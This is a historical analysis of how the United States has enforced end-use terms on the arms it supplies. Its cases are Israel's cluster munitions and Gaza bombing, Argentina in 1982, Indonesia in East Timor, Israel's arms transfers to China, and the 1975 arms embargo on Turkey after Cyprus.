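Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon again during its war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. United Nations personnel found unexploded bomblets, including 559 M-42s, which artillery shells carry, and 663 M-77s, which come from longer-range rockets. The State Department opened an inquiry that August. An Israeli embassy spokesman said Israel had many kinds of cluster bomb, some of which were neither American-made nor subject to American restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigates Israel’s Use of Cluster Bombs*. Israel's own production had already lessened the effect of the 1982 ban. In 2006 it also made the evidence harder to assess, because investigators had to establish who had made each bomblet.

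In January 2007 the department told Congress in a preliminary report that Israel may have broken its terms. Some accounts, such as Truthdig's *Israeli Bombing ‘Broke U.S. Arms Deal Terms’*, described the report as a finding that Israel had broken them. The department never published a final judgment.

Congress responded with a rule that required no judgment about Israel. A spending law passed in December 2007 barred the export of cluster munitions to any country if more than 1% of their bomblets failed to explode. The buyer also had to agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians were known to be present. Congress has since renewed these limits.

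The 1% standard restricts the product, whoever buys it. Officials can test a shell's failure rate before export, without visiting a battlefield or judging who the aggressor was. The standard would have excluded most older American cluster weapons. But presidents can find ways around such a rule too, as President Biden did in 2023 when he used a waiver to give Ukraine shells with a higher failure rate.

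### Gaza and the heavy bombs

The war that followed Hamas's attack of October 2023 led to the most detailed official assessment so far of how Israel uses American weapons. In February 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20, which required recipients of American arms to give written assurances that they would obey international humanitarian law and not arbitrarily obstruct American-backed humanitarian aid. The State Department then had to report to Congress on whether the assurances from countries at war were credible.

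In its report of May 10, 2024, the State Department said it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in instances inconsistent with its obligations under humanitarian law or with best practices for limiting civilian harm. The department also said that Israel had not shared complete information and that the department could not reach conclusions about particular incidents, but it found Israel's assurances credible enough for arms supplies to continue.

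The phrase "reasonable to assess" is stronger than "may have" but had no more legal effect. The memorandum also measured Israel's conduct by the laws of war, but the AECA's penalty depends on whether a country used weapons for an unauthorized purpose. An army can break the laws of war while fighting in self-defense, and the report did not say that Israel's war had any other purpose.

That month Biden also held back a shipment of 1,800 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each and 1,700 weighing 500 pounds. He threatened to withhold other offensive weapons if Israel attacked the crowded city of Rafah. Most other American arms continued to arrive, and Israel went ahead with the attack. Biden released the smaller bombs in July, and President Trump released the larger ones in January 2025, within days of taking office. Trump rescinded the memorandum the following month, which removed the requirement for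 assurances and reports but left the AECA's terms in force.

Biden faced a stronger political backlash than Reagan had. Republicans accused him of abandoning an ally during a war. The New York Times had carried no criticism from members of Congress in either party in the days after Reagan's remark about the F-16s. Opposition to arming Israel has since grown among Democrats. In July 2025, 27 senators, a majority of the Democratic caucus, voted to block a sale of rifles to Israel, but 70 voted against.

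### Argentina: a $6 million suspension

The Reagan administration used the same formula for Argentina in 1982. Argentina had used American equipment to seize the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on April 2. On April 30 the State Department told Congress that Argentina "may" have substantially violated its agreements, and suspended all remaining deliveries under commitments the United States had made before October 1978. Other restrictions on military aid were already in place.

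This left only about $6 million in orders to block, for assorted ship and aircraft spare parts, according to a memo by Shultz in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XIII*. The department told the Pentagon's arms sales agency to stop handing over goods to Argentina or its agents in the United States and to store them in American-controlled facilities. It also reviewed Argentine requests to land cargo planes at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington.

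Enforcing end-use terms was at most one of the motives for the suspension. The administration told London that it was suspending military exports as one of several steps "in support of the United Kingdom". The Joint Chiefs of Staff later attributed the sanctions to Argentina's refusal to accept a UN Security Council resolution. The timing also suggests other motives. Haig had spent most of April trying to mediate. According to a memo quoted in an online forum thread, *U.S. law governing use of U.S.-origin equipment*, a State Department official advised during that effort against sending Congress any letter about a violation, since it could undermine talks with Argentina. If the quotation is accurate, officials waited to report a possible violation until they no longer needed Argentina's cooperation, although the law requires a prompt report.

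The suspension ended on September 24, three months after Britain retook the islands. Britain had asked Washington to wait as long as possible, arguing that a rearmed Argentina would force it to keep more troops in the South Atlantic and fewer in NATO. The Joint Chiefs favored resuming supplies because France had already done so, the Soviet Union might otherwise step in, and deliveries would give Washington influence over a new Argentine government (State Department). After a formal finding, the AECA would have required Argentina to promise not to repeat the violation, but neither the Joint Chiefs' memo nor Shultz's mentions such a promise. Shultz planned to inform the suppliers and answer any press questions, but make no announcement.

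### Indonesia: a suspension that stopped almost nothing

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony that had just declared independence, on December 7, 1975. President Ford and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had met President Suharto in Jakarta the day before. Suharto asked for their understanding if he took "rapid or drastic action", and Ford said they would not press him on the issue. Kissinger warned that using American weapons could create problems, but added that "it depends on how we construe it", whether as self-defense or as a foreign operation. Burr and Evans (2001) published the record of the conversation in *Ford, Kissinger and the Indonesian Invasion, 1975-76*.

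Within a week of Indonesia's invasion of East Timor, the National Security Council had a list of the weapons the invaders had used, and Washington knew how much of the equipment was American. American-supplied destroyer escorts had shelled East Timor, marines had come ashore from American landing craft, and American transport planes had dropped the paratroops, according to *A Quarter Century of U.S. Support for Occupation* (Simpson, 2005).

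The Ford administration began a "policy review" and stopped issuing new letters of offer and new orders for military aid to Indonesia. Equipment already on order continued to arrive. Burr and Evans found that the administration also made four new offers during the review, including spare parts for the OV-10 Bronco, a counterinsurgency plane that Indonesia flew in the invasion. But according to an internal memo cited by Simpson, the State Department "quietly stopped certifying" to the Pentagon any further deliveries in January 1976. Items already certified may have kept moving. The memo also says there was no formal suspension and no publicity, so the measure could hardly have served as a public warning.

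Records of Kissinger's meetings show that the review allowed him to avoid acting on the conclusion of the department's own experts that Indonesia had broken the terms. On December 18 he rebuked his staff for recommending in writing that the United States cut off arms because of the violation, as he worried that someone would leak the recommendation. If Congress asked, the answer would be "We cut it off while we are studying it", and he intended to resume deliveries in January. He also wondered aloud whether the United States could construe a Communist government in the middle of Indonesia as grounds for self-defense.

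The administration finished the review in late May 1976 and resumed aid and sales in July. Perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 Timorese died in the first year of the violence. A real cutoff might have mattered, because in April an Indonesian general had told American officers that his forces were short of ammunition of every caliber and needed helicopters.

### Two readings of "may have violated"

An administration that reports a possible violation and stops there complies with the AECA. Critics can still call this evasion, because the law's penalties are unusable if the President never makes a finding. Legal uncertainty doesn't fully explain the practice, since officials ruled quickly on Entebbe and Tunis, where they could clear Israel, but left the question open when the answer might have obliged them to act. The 1982 inquiry also supports the view that they were avoiding such an obligation, because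 within three months the State Department no longer expected the inquiry to produce findings. Indonesia is the clearest example of this motive, although in that case the administration didn't send Congress a letter.

The formula can also be read as a way for presidents to put pressure on a government whose help they needed. In July 1982 the American envoy Philip Habib was trying to negotiate the PLO's departure from Beirut, which required Israel's agreement. A formal finding would have ended all American arms credits to Israel, and Reagan could not have waived that part of the penalty. White House officials saw the suspension as a way to signal concern without provoking an open quarrel. The Christian Science Monitor's July editorial *Welcome step on cluster bombs* called the suspension the minimum but accepted that a dispute over the law might have damaged the talks.

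This defense is convincing for the F-16s, where Reagan withheld something valuable and eventually stated his condition, but weak for cluster munitions. Israel apologized for using them in 1978 and used them again in 1982. It gave new assurances in 1988 and used them again in 2006. If the aim was to change how Israel used these weapons, neither talks nor a six-year ban achieved it.

Reagan got a much quicker response when he made a broader threat. On August 12, 1982, more than three weeks into the ban, he telephoned Prime Minister Menachem Begin after seeing pictures of civilians killed in Beirut. He told Begin that the shelling had to stop or "our entire future relationship was endangered". Begin called back 20 minutes later to say he had ordered a halt, which held at least for a time.

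## Exclusion from joint projects: Israel's arms trade with China

In April 2005 the Pentagon stopped giving Israel some information about the F-35, a fighter jet the United States was developing with its allies. The Pentagon believed Israel was secretly upgrading attack drones for China. Over the next few months it suspended other joint work, blacklisted a senior Israeli official and demanded that Israel change its export laws, and Israel gave in on nearly every point.

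The dispute is the closest arms precedent for the main worry about AI chips, that a partner will let China have American technology. But it is unclear whether the drone upgrade involved any American technology, and if it did not, Israel broke no retransfer terms. The evidence that Israel passed American technology to China in the 1980s and early 1990s was stronger, yet Washington did much less about it.

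### The inspector general's report of 1992

Israel began selling arms to China around 1980, more than a decade before the two countries had diplomatic relations. By 2000 they had made over sixty defense deals, worth an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013). Israel's arms makers earned more than 70% of their income from exports. The deals also gave Israel influence, and in the 1980s it persuaded China to stop sending ballistic missiles to Arab countries.

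Many of Israel's weapons contained American parts or drew on American designs, so Israel needed US consent to sell them on. In 1990, the office of Sherman Funk, the State Department's inspector general, began an audit because American companies complained that the department was slow to process export licenses. Funk came across evidence that Israel was not seeking US consent. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency showed the auditors a thick file of their objections to licenses for Israel, all of which the licensing office had ignored, according to *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers* (Clarke, 1995).

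Funk released his report on April 1, 1992. He wrote that "a major recipient" of American military technology had engaged in a "systematic and growing pattern of unauthorized transfers" since about 1983. The public version did not name the country, but the classified version named Israel, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Dept Clears Israel on Patriots*.

Much of the report concerned the State Department's failures. The bureau responsible for arms exports had ignored scores of intelligence reports of apparent violations and had not passed them to Congress. It had made only three or four end-use checks in Israel, despite thousands of commercial sales, and none involved a major weapons system. In one case, inspectors found American telemetry equipment being used in a prohibited way, but the licensing office declined to act and closed the file, according to a summary of the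 State Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Audit* (1992). Funk recommended that the department estimate the value of the transfers, recover the money where the law allowed, and make future licenses depend on thorough checks. He also wanted it to discipline the assistant secretary who ran the bureau.

Few of the suspected transfers to China were direct shipments of American weapons. Clarke reported that Israeli engineers took American weapons apart, copied the designs with alterations and sold the results as Israeli products. Israel's Python-3 air-to-air missile, for example, was adapted from the American Sidewinder. Israel sold it to China, which apparently sold its own version to Iraq. Israeli officials argued that they had transformed any American technology so completely that the product was now Israeli. Most American officials held that US controls still applied if any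 part of the weapon or its underlying technology came from the United States.

The bureau protested that Funk's auditors treated any story in an intelligence publication as true. *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, cited an interagency review that had found "almost all" reports of Israeli violations not credible. A congressional source told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that the unauthorized sales seemed to amount to "screws, nuts and bolts". But the director of the CIA had written in 1990 that the intelligence was highly credible. Clarke, who relied heavily on unnamed officials, was told that a secret Israeli government study had confirmed Funk's main findings.

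Some unauthorized transfers probably took place, though their scale is uncertain. In January 1995 the executive branch notified Congress of two unauthorized Israeli retransfers of commercially sold items. Around the same time David Ivri, the director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, acknowledged that "some technology on aircraft" had gone to China, but admitted no wrongdoing.

The penalties were light. The State Department delayed some licenses in 1991, and from 1992 it withheld those for Python-3 components. The assistant secretary received a mild reprimand and moved to the staff of the National Security Council. The United States never made a formal finding of a substantial violation, which would have threatened Israel's military aid, worth at least $1.8 billion a year. The Clinton administration then relaxed the limits on technology for Israel, especially after Israel's 1993 accord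 with the PLO.

### The Patriot inspection

In March 1992, while Funk's report was awaiting release, an American official disclosed intelligence that Israel might have given China technology from the Patriot, the American system that had defended Israel against Iraqi missiles the year before. China could have used the technology to modify its ballistic missiles so that they could evade American defenses. Israel denied the charge and invited inspectors. Benjamin Netanyahu, then a deputy minister, said there was "not a speck of truth" in it.

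The United States sent a 17-member inspection team, according to Kumaraswamy's *Israel-China Relations and Phalcon Controversy*. The team found no evidence of a transfer, and on April 2 the State Department gave Israel "a clean bill of health on the Patriot issue".

The Pentagon did not join in clearing Israel. Clarke wrote that many officials dismissed the inspection because they believed Israel had given China technical documents. Inspectors could confirm that no Patriots were missing in Israel, but not whether someone had copied the manuals. In January 1993 the departing CIA director, Robert Gates, said China had obtained Patriot technology but that officials disagreed about whether it came from Israel. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney reportedly concluded that it did.

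A Patriot transfer would clearly have broken Israel's terms, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one occurred. When the State Department cleared Israel, it made Funk's broader findings easier to dismiss, even though his report did not deal with the Patriot.

### The Phalcon radar aircraft

In 1996 Israel agreed to equip four Russian-supplied aircraft for China with the Phalcon, a long-range radar that can track many aircraft and ships at once. The deal was worth about $1 billion and would have given China its first airborne early-warning system. The United States objected that the system could tip the military balance between China and Taiwan.

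Washington did not accuse Israel of a retransfer. *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal* (Boese, 2000) reports that American officials themselves believed the Phalcon contained no US technology. The United States had no legal right to forbid the sale, so it used its general influence over Israel to try to stop it.

The United States had known about the sale since June 1996. American officials said they had objected regularly from then on, but Kumaraswamy cites Israeli accounts that Washington kept quiet until October 1999, when the first aircraft landed in Israel to receive its radar. In April 2000, Defense Secretary William Cohen publicly objected while standing beside Prime Minister Ehud Barak in Israel. Barak replied that Israel also had to honor its contracts.

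Members of Congress then threatened Israel's aid. Representative Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for that aid, proposed withholding $250 million, the price of one Phalcon, from the $2.82 billion requested. Five senior senators implied in a letter that the deal could also cost Israel the much larger package it wanted as part of a possible peace agreement with Syria. The State Department's spokesman said aid should not be tied to the radar deal, so at that stage the harsher threat came from Congress.

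On July 11, 2000, the first day of the Camp David peace talks with the Palestinians, Barak told President Clinton that Israel would not complete the sale. Barak needed American support at the talks. Boese reported in *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal* that Callahan dropped his proposal after Israel informed him of the decision.

Israel bore the cost of canceling. China claimed $2 billion, according to Flight International, and in March 2002 Israel agreed to pay $350 million, of which about $190 million to $200 million was a refund of what China had already paid. Two years later, Israel sold three Phalcon aircraft to India for $1.1 billion with American approval, the Arms Control Association reported. Washington had evidently objected mainly to China as the radar's buyer.

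### The Harpy drones

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that flies over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it and explodes. By 1999 Israel had sold China about a hundred of them for an estimated $55 million to $70 million, according to *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005). The original Harpy contained no American technology. Israel told Washington about the sale, and Washington was unhappy but did not explicitly object.

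In 2004 China sent parts of the drones back to Israel for what Israel said was routine maintenance. By December the Pentagon believed Israel was upgrading them, possibly with sensors that could find a radar even after its operators switched it off. That would have endangered Taiwan's defenses and any American forces that came to help.

American officials also argued that the upgrade used technology the United States had shared with Israel, FlightGlobal reported. If they were right, Israel needed American consent, which it did not have. But press accounts describe no technical evidence for the claim, and Israel maintained that it was only refurbishing old drones.

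The Pentagon also had a complaint that did not depend on where the technology came from. After the Phalcon dispute, Israel had agreed to consult Washington about arms sales to China, and in January 2003 it promised not to export anything there that could harm American security. Shichor wrote that Washington regarded the upgrade as a new deal that Israel should have reported, while Israel considered it part of the original sale. If Washington was right, Israel had broken a promise to the United States, but not a retransfer term under the AECA.

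### What the Pentagon withheld and demanded

The Pentagon made its April decision on the F-35 after months of private argument. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*, the Israeli newspaper *Ha'aretz* reported in June that the United States had also suspended work with Israel on high-tech equipment for ground troops and wanted details of more than 60 Israeli deals with China. The House of Representatives passed a provision that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying from any company that sold arms to China, which was a direct threat to Israeli manufacturers.

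Washington told Israel not to return the drones, even though China owned them. It also wanted senior officials removed, above all Amos Yaron, the director general of the Defense Ministry. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, reportedly believed Yaron had concealed what the Harpy deal involved. Defense Minister Shaul Mofaz at first refused to replace him. Israel soon replaced other senior defense officials, and in June its foreign minister apologized in public. Washington then reportedly asked for a written apology from Mofaz and a stricter export law within 18 months, according to The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties*. Mofaz canceled a trip to Washington in July over the unresolved demands.

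He and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld signed a classified understanding on August 12. Israel agreed to consult the United States on arms sales to China, adopt international controls on sensitive technology and reorganize its licensing. A Pentagon spokesman said the understanding "doesn't create any veto power for the United States", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China* described the understanding as an effective veto. Evron later reported that Israel must get American approval to export certain items to China and that deals sometimes collapse during the wait, which supports the *Post*'s description.

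The Pentagon wanted Israel to carry out the understanding before cooperation resumed, and it kept Yaron on its blacklist until he retired later that year. Flight International reported that Israel would stay out of the F-35 program until its parliament passed the new law. But in November Rumsfeld let Israel back in without waiting for the legislation, according to Globes' *Israel back in F-35 fighter project*. The formal exclusion had lasted about seven months. Israel had also agreed to compensate China for the Harpies, but the two countries were still negotiating the terms after the August understanding.

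### Israel's new export controls

Israel carried out the reform even though it was already back in the program. Until 2006, one unit of the Defense Ministry both promoted and licensed arms exports. Israel then moved licensing to a new Defense Export Control Directorate, and in 2007 it passed an export control law. The foreign and trade ministries gained a formal role in decisions, and companies needed licenses for a wider range of products. The directorate is still part of the Defense Ministry, but it is not responsible for finding buyers.

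Israel's arms exports to China stopped. According to Evron, the ministry became so cautious that critics accused it of blocking exports the United States allowed its own companies to make. For example, Israeli companies could not supply security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, while Western companies did.

Israeli civilian technology continued to reach China. Trade between Israel and China grew from about $860 million in 2000 to over $8 billion in 2012, and integrated circuits were among Israel's main high-tech exports. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei ran a development center in Israel through a local firm and recruited experienced engineers. Evron notes that some of this technology could help China's military. The reform stopped the arms sales that had angered Washington, but its controls were poorly suited to know-how that moved through ordinary companies and universities.

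### A rival's gain or Israel's dependence

The Harpy episode seems to support the claim that the United States punishes partners harder for helping a rival than for harming third parties. Reagan withheld shells that Israel could make for itself after Israel used cluster munitions in populated parts of Lebanon. But Israel lost access to the most important fighter program in the West and had to change its laws after it serviced drones worth at most $70 million for China.

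But China had also gained from the transfers that Funk described, and the response then was mild. Derek Mitchell, who had directed China affairs at the Pentagon in the late 1990s, said that Israel had several times sent China equipment built with American technology, with little consequence, according to The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*. By 2000, Washington's view of China had changed. China had been a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but American planners were now worried about fighting it over Taiwan. In Congress, members had accused Funk of harming Israel in 1992, but some of Israel's longtime supporters opposed the Phalcon sale in 2000. So the claim holds only for a country that Washington expects it might have to fight, and even then not reliably. Pakistan received only a private letter in 2019 after moving its F-16s to places where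 China might have examined them, though nobody had shown that China learned anything.

Israel's dependence on the United States may better explain the outcome. Kumaraswamy argues that the United States has extraordinary leverage over Israel even when a technology is entirely Israeli. Israel wanted to buy 100 F-35s and had no comparable supplier. Withholding components had been much less effective. A former director general of the Defense Ministry said in 1992 that when Washington refused a license for American parts, Israel made its own. The American demand in 2005 was also fairly easy to meet. Israel's arms sales to China had been shrinking since Russia began offering cheaper weapons in the 1990s, and ending them did not require Israel to stop a war it considered necessary.

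Israel's dependence on the United States helps explain why it yielded, but is a weaker explanation for why Washington pushed. Israel also relied on American aid in 1992, when the first Bush administration was holding up $10 billion in loan guarantees to make it stop building settlements in the West Bank. The administration did not use that leverage over technology.

Europe is a rough comparison, because it depended on Washington much less than Israel did. In 2005 the European Union was considering lifting its embargo on arms sales to China, and American officials pressed it not to. When Europeans pointed to Israel's sales, the Americans reportedly promised that Israel would get no special treatment. The effort slowed that year, but a new Chinese law authorizing force against Taiwan had also alarmed European governments.

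## Embargo by act of Congress: Turkey after the 1974 Cyprus invasion

On February 5, 1975, the United States cut off arms to Turkey, a NATO ally that had received more than 90% of its military equipment from American sources. Congress had written the embargo into law over President Ford's objections after Turkey used American weapons to invade Cyprus. Of the nine cases in the Congressional Research Service's 2012 review, this is the only one in which Congress imposed the penalty itself. Turkey did not withdraw, and its troops are still on the island.

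### The 1947 agreement and the invasion

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union pressed Turkey over the straits that lead out of the Black Sea and claimed territory in eastern Turkey. Turkey turned to the United States for support, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In the aid agreement that followed in July 1947, Turkey promised to get US consent before using American equipment for any purpose other than the one it was supplied for.

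The United States had warned Turkey a decade before the 1974 invasion that such terms applied to Cyprus, an island with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority. In June 1964, when Turkey was threatening to invade, President Lyndon Johnson wrote that it should not use American-supplied equipment for landings there.

On July 15, 1974, Greece's military junta overthrew the president of Cyprus to unite the island with Greece. Turkey landed troops five days later. It accepted a ceasefire on July 22, but on August 14 it attacked again and within two days held about 40% of the island. It then expelled some 200,000 Greek Cypriots from the north, according to the Pentagon's official history, *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*. The 30,000 to 40,000 Turkish troops involved used American weapons.

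Turkey's legal defense was the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, which let Britain, Greece or Turkey intervene if one of them judged that the Cypriot constitution was under threat. This defense fits the July landing much better than the August offensive, because the treaty allowed a country to act alone only to restore the constitutional order. By August the junta had collapsed and the man it had installed in Cyprus had resigned. Even if the treaty gave Turkey a right to intervene, it did not provide American consent to use American weapons.

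The laws then in force made a country ineligible for arms if it committed a substantial violation, but they set out no procedure for deciding whether one had occurred. Many members of Congress thought Turkey had obviously committed one. Ford disagreed, but he did not argue in either of his messages vetoing their bills that Turkey had complied. In his memoirs he complained that Congress had ignored the fact that Greek Cypriot forces had also used American weapons and that the junta bore most of the blame for the crisis, but neither point shows that Turkey kept its own promise.

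### From a quiet hold to a law

The executive branch improvised its first response. On July 20 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger halted military shipments to both Greece and Turkey. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was furious when he found out. He told a colleague that shipments were "not to be cut off" but not to arrive either, and that officials should cite "technical delays". He feared that if the government announced a cutoff, it could never resume deliveries.

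From late July the administration suspended new arms credits, loan guarantees and major cash sales to Turkey, but let it keep buying spare parts. This did not satisfy Congress, and on September 24 the House voted 306 to 90 to cut off aid, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

The House attached the cutoff to a stopgap spending resolution that several government departments needed to operate. The version that reached Ford said military aid would stop until the President certified that Turkey was complying with US arms law and that the parties had made substantial progress on military forces in Cyprus (Voteview). The first condition enforced the end-use terms, while the second used the violation as leverage for a settlement, which Turkey could not deliver alone.

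Ford (1974) argued in *Veto of Continuing Appropriations Resolution* that a cutoff would weaken American influence over both sides and endanger NATO. The House voted 223 to 134 to override the veto, 15 votes short of the required two-thirds (Voteview). Ford also vetoed Congress's next version, warning in *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1975* that Congress would bear "full responsibility" if it forced the United States out of the negotiations. The House voted 161 to 83 to override that veto, two votes short (Voteview). The Pentagon's history wrongly says the House overrode both vetoes.

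Ford accepted a third version because it let him delay the embargo. He used that power at once, and used a similar one when Congress made the embargo permanent in December. Turkey's access to American arms therefore changed repeatedly:

| Period | Turkey's position |
|---|---|
| Late July to October 17, 1974 | Partial suspension by the executive |
| October 17 to December 10, 1974 | Embargo enacted but waived |
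| December 10 to 30, 1974 | Embargo in force |
| December 30, 1974 to February 5, 1975 | Embargo waived again |
| February 5 to October 6, 1975 | Embargo in full force |
| October 6, 1975 to September 26, 1978 | Partial embargo, which Congress adjusted several times |

The administration used the delays to prepare for the embargo. In January 1975 the Pentagon notified Congress of a $230 million offer to upgrade Turkey's tanks, which critics saw as an attempt to rush aid through before the deadline. On the day the embargo took full effect, Ford called it "clearly incompatible" with American interests and urged Congress to reverse it (*Statement on Suspension of United States Military Assistance to Turkey*, 1975). Turkish leaders therefore had good reason to expect the embargo would not last.

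### What Turkey lost

The embargo blocked even equipment that Turkey had already bought. Turkey was paying installments, interest and storage fees on 24 F-4E fighters that the United States would not deliver, much as Pakistan later paid for F-16s it never received.

The Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that Turkey's air force would no longer be an effective fighting force in about six months and that its navy would deteriorate badly in nine. The army could keep its units going for up to a year, with some loss of capability. Some members of Congress welcomed the forecast. Senator Thomas Eagleton said he hoped the damage would be severe enough to force Turkey to make concessions.

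In August 1975, six months into the full embargo, an interagency study found serious but uneven damage to Turkey's forces. The air force was stripping some aircraft to repair others, and its pilots were flying less, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSSM 227*. The air force had partly made up for this by buying new F-104 fighters from Italy. The army was running short of tank parts. The navy had suffered least and was getting new submarines from West Germany.

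Turkey's NATO allies undercut the embargo, though they could not replace American supplies. US intelligence agencies had concluded in February that Turkey had "no satisfactory alternative" in the near term (Office of the Historian's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum*). In June, Turkey also raised its own share of a $2.9 billion modernization program by about half and shortened the schedule to six years.

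According to the study, Turkey was unlikely to meet its main military needs from its own factories "for many years, if ever". This proved too pessimistic in the long run. Turkey founded the military electronics company Aselsan in 1975 and now exports armed drones and warships. The embargo strengthened the political case for a domestic arms industry, but Turkey had already established a state aircraft company in 1973 and had been reconsidering its reliance on Washington since Johnson's letter. Turkey still relied on the United States in the 1980s, when it chose the American F-16 as its main fighter and assembled the jets under license.

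### What the United States lost

Turkey hosted 26 American surveillance stations, some of which monitored Soviet missile tests and naval movements. In June 1975 it declared that the United States had broken their 1969 defense agreement by withholding military aid, and that Turkey was no longer bound by it. The United States rejected this claim. Turkey waited to see whether Congress would relent before acting against the stations.

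The Senate voted 41 to 40 in May to resume most military aid, but on July 24 the House voted 223 to 206 against partly lifting the embargo. Turkey promptly suspended operations at four major intelligence sites and a radio navigation station, and took control of the other American facilities. It left Incirlik air base open for NATO missions, which let it retaliate against the United States without endangering its place in the alliance.

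Ford (1975), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House Urging Reconsideration of House Action*, called the installations "not replaceable". A Pentagon assessment the following year largely supported this claim. Through the closures, the United States had lost more than 80% of the information it collected from sites in Turkey, and half of its information about Soviet forces around the Black Sea and in the southwestern Soviet Union. Its total information about Soviet missile tests fell by only 15%, because it had other sources, but some of the lost data was unique.

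Ford tried to soften the embargo without waiting for Congress. Pentagon lawyers thought he could use a security exception to provide $50 million in spare parts, and GAO agreed. On July 31 he offered emergency aid to Turkey, which refused and wanted its full right to buy arms restored. Kissinger put the offer at $50 million, while Turkish officials said no one had mentioned an amount, according to a Washington Post report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Turkey* file.

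In October the House voted 237 to 176 to ease the embargo, after enough members concluded that it would not sway Turkey. The new law released $185 million of equipment that Turkey had ordered before February, including the F-4Es, and let Turkey buy arms commercially as long as it kept to the ceasefire in Cyprus. Turkey kept the American sites closed anyway. Schlesinger complained that Turkey had learned its "blackmail power" over the sites.

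Turkey's price for reopening the American bases there rose. In March 1976 Kissinger agreed to provide $1 billion over four years under a new defense agreement, which Congress never approved. Greece then demanded similar terms for the bases on its territory.

### Whether the embargo changed Turkish conduct

Turkey made none of the concessions Congress wanted. It would not withdraw its troops or let Greek refugees return to the area it controlled. Eight days after the embargo took full effect, Turkish Cypriot leaders proclaimed a separate state in the north. Turkey did observe the ceasefire, but it had stopped advancing in August 1974, before Congress acted, and already held more land than it had set out to take.

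Ford and Kissinger argued that the embargo prevented a settlement because no Turkish leader could be seen giving in to it. Ford told congressional leaders that there were signs Greece and Turkey could agree if the United States did not "hold a club" over one of them. There is little evidence that the embargo prevented a settlement. It did not produce one, but Turkey also kept its troops in Cyprus after Congress eased the embargo in 1975 and ended it in 1978.

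A partner that depends on American arms does not always yield to American pressure. Israel retreated over arms sales to China in 2005, but Turkey, which depended on the United States for arms at least as much, held out. One reason is that Turkey was being asked to give up much more. The 1975 study described Cyprus as a matter of "intense national commitment" on which Turkey had spent so much that changing course would be exceedingly difficult. Turkey could also hurt the United States in return, which Israel could not easily do. And the Pentagon, which applied the pressure on Israel in 2005, was lobbying in 1975 to end the pressure on Turkey.

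A longer embargo with the President's support might have worked better. The full embargo lasted about eight months, which was too short for Turkey's army to deteriorate as the Pentagon had predicted. But a longer one would have weakened NATO's defenses further and kept the intelligence sites closed.

### Deterrence and the rule of law

Defenders of the embargo can reply that it had another purpose besides getting Turkey out of Cyprus. If the United States had kept supplying an army that was openly breaking its terms, other recipients would have concluded that the United States would not enforce them.

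There is little evidence that the embargo deterred other recipients. Indonesia invaded East Timor with American weapons in December 1975, while a partial embargo on Turkey was still in force, and Israel's disputed operations in Lebanon began in 1978. Some government may have decided against an attack because of what had happened to Turkey, but no clear example is known.

U.S. officials may have learned from the embargo to avoid finding that an arms recipient had broken its terms. By the time Kissinger rebuked his staff for putting Indonesia's violation in writing, he had spent more than a year fighting Congress over Turkey.

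The legal argument is stronger. Brumage writes in *Turkish Arms Embargo Part II* that the Senate acted on the claim that Turkey had violated the Foreign Assistance Act. The August offensive makes that claim hard to dispute, and if it was right, the law already required the United States to stop supplying Turkey. Ford's warnings about NATO were good reasons for Congress to change the law or grant an exception, but they did not entitle him to ignore it. On this view, the embargo succeeded because it applied the penalty, although it did serious harm and Congress lifted most of it within a year.

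In 1978, President Carter asked Congress to end what remained of the embargo. The House agreed by 208 to 205, and Carter lifted it on September 26. Congress kept some oversight by requiring the President to report every 60 days on progress toward a Cyprus settlement (OpenJurist's *22 USC 2373*), but it did not make Turkey's withdrawal a condition of further arms.

### Why Congress prevailed in 1974

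Ford's two vetoes stood, but Congress still got the cutoff. It succeeded because it had put the cutoff in a bill that funded federal departments, so each veto also blocked that money. Ford eventually settled for delaying the cutoff.

The politics were also unusually favorable to a cutoff. Nixon had resigned over Watergate in August, leaving an unelected successor and a Congress eager to reclaim power over foreign policy. Greece had just returned to democracy, so members who had disliked the junta could now take Greece's side. The United States had about 1.25 million Greek Americans and an estimated 54,000 ethnic Turks. Greek Orthodox churches in West Virginia were among those who wrote to Senator Robert Byrd (Byrd Center's *The Turkish Arms Embargo Part I*). This pressure overcame opposition from the leaders of both parties in both chambers.

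### The Chadha ruling and after

In 1974 Congress also gave itself the power to block major arms sales by *concurrent resolution*, which both chambers must pass but which does not go to the President, so he cannot veto it. Congress never blocked a sale this way. In 1981 the House voted against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate let the sale proceed by 52 to 48.

The Supreme Court removed this power in June 1983 in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, a deportation case in which the House alone had overruled the executive. The Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. Concurrent resolutions against arms sales were not presented to the President, so in 1986 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which a President can veto.

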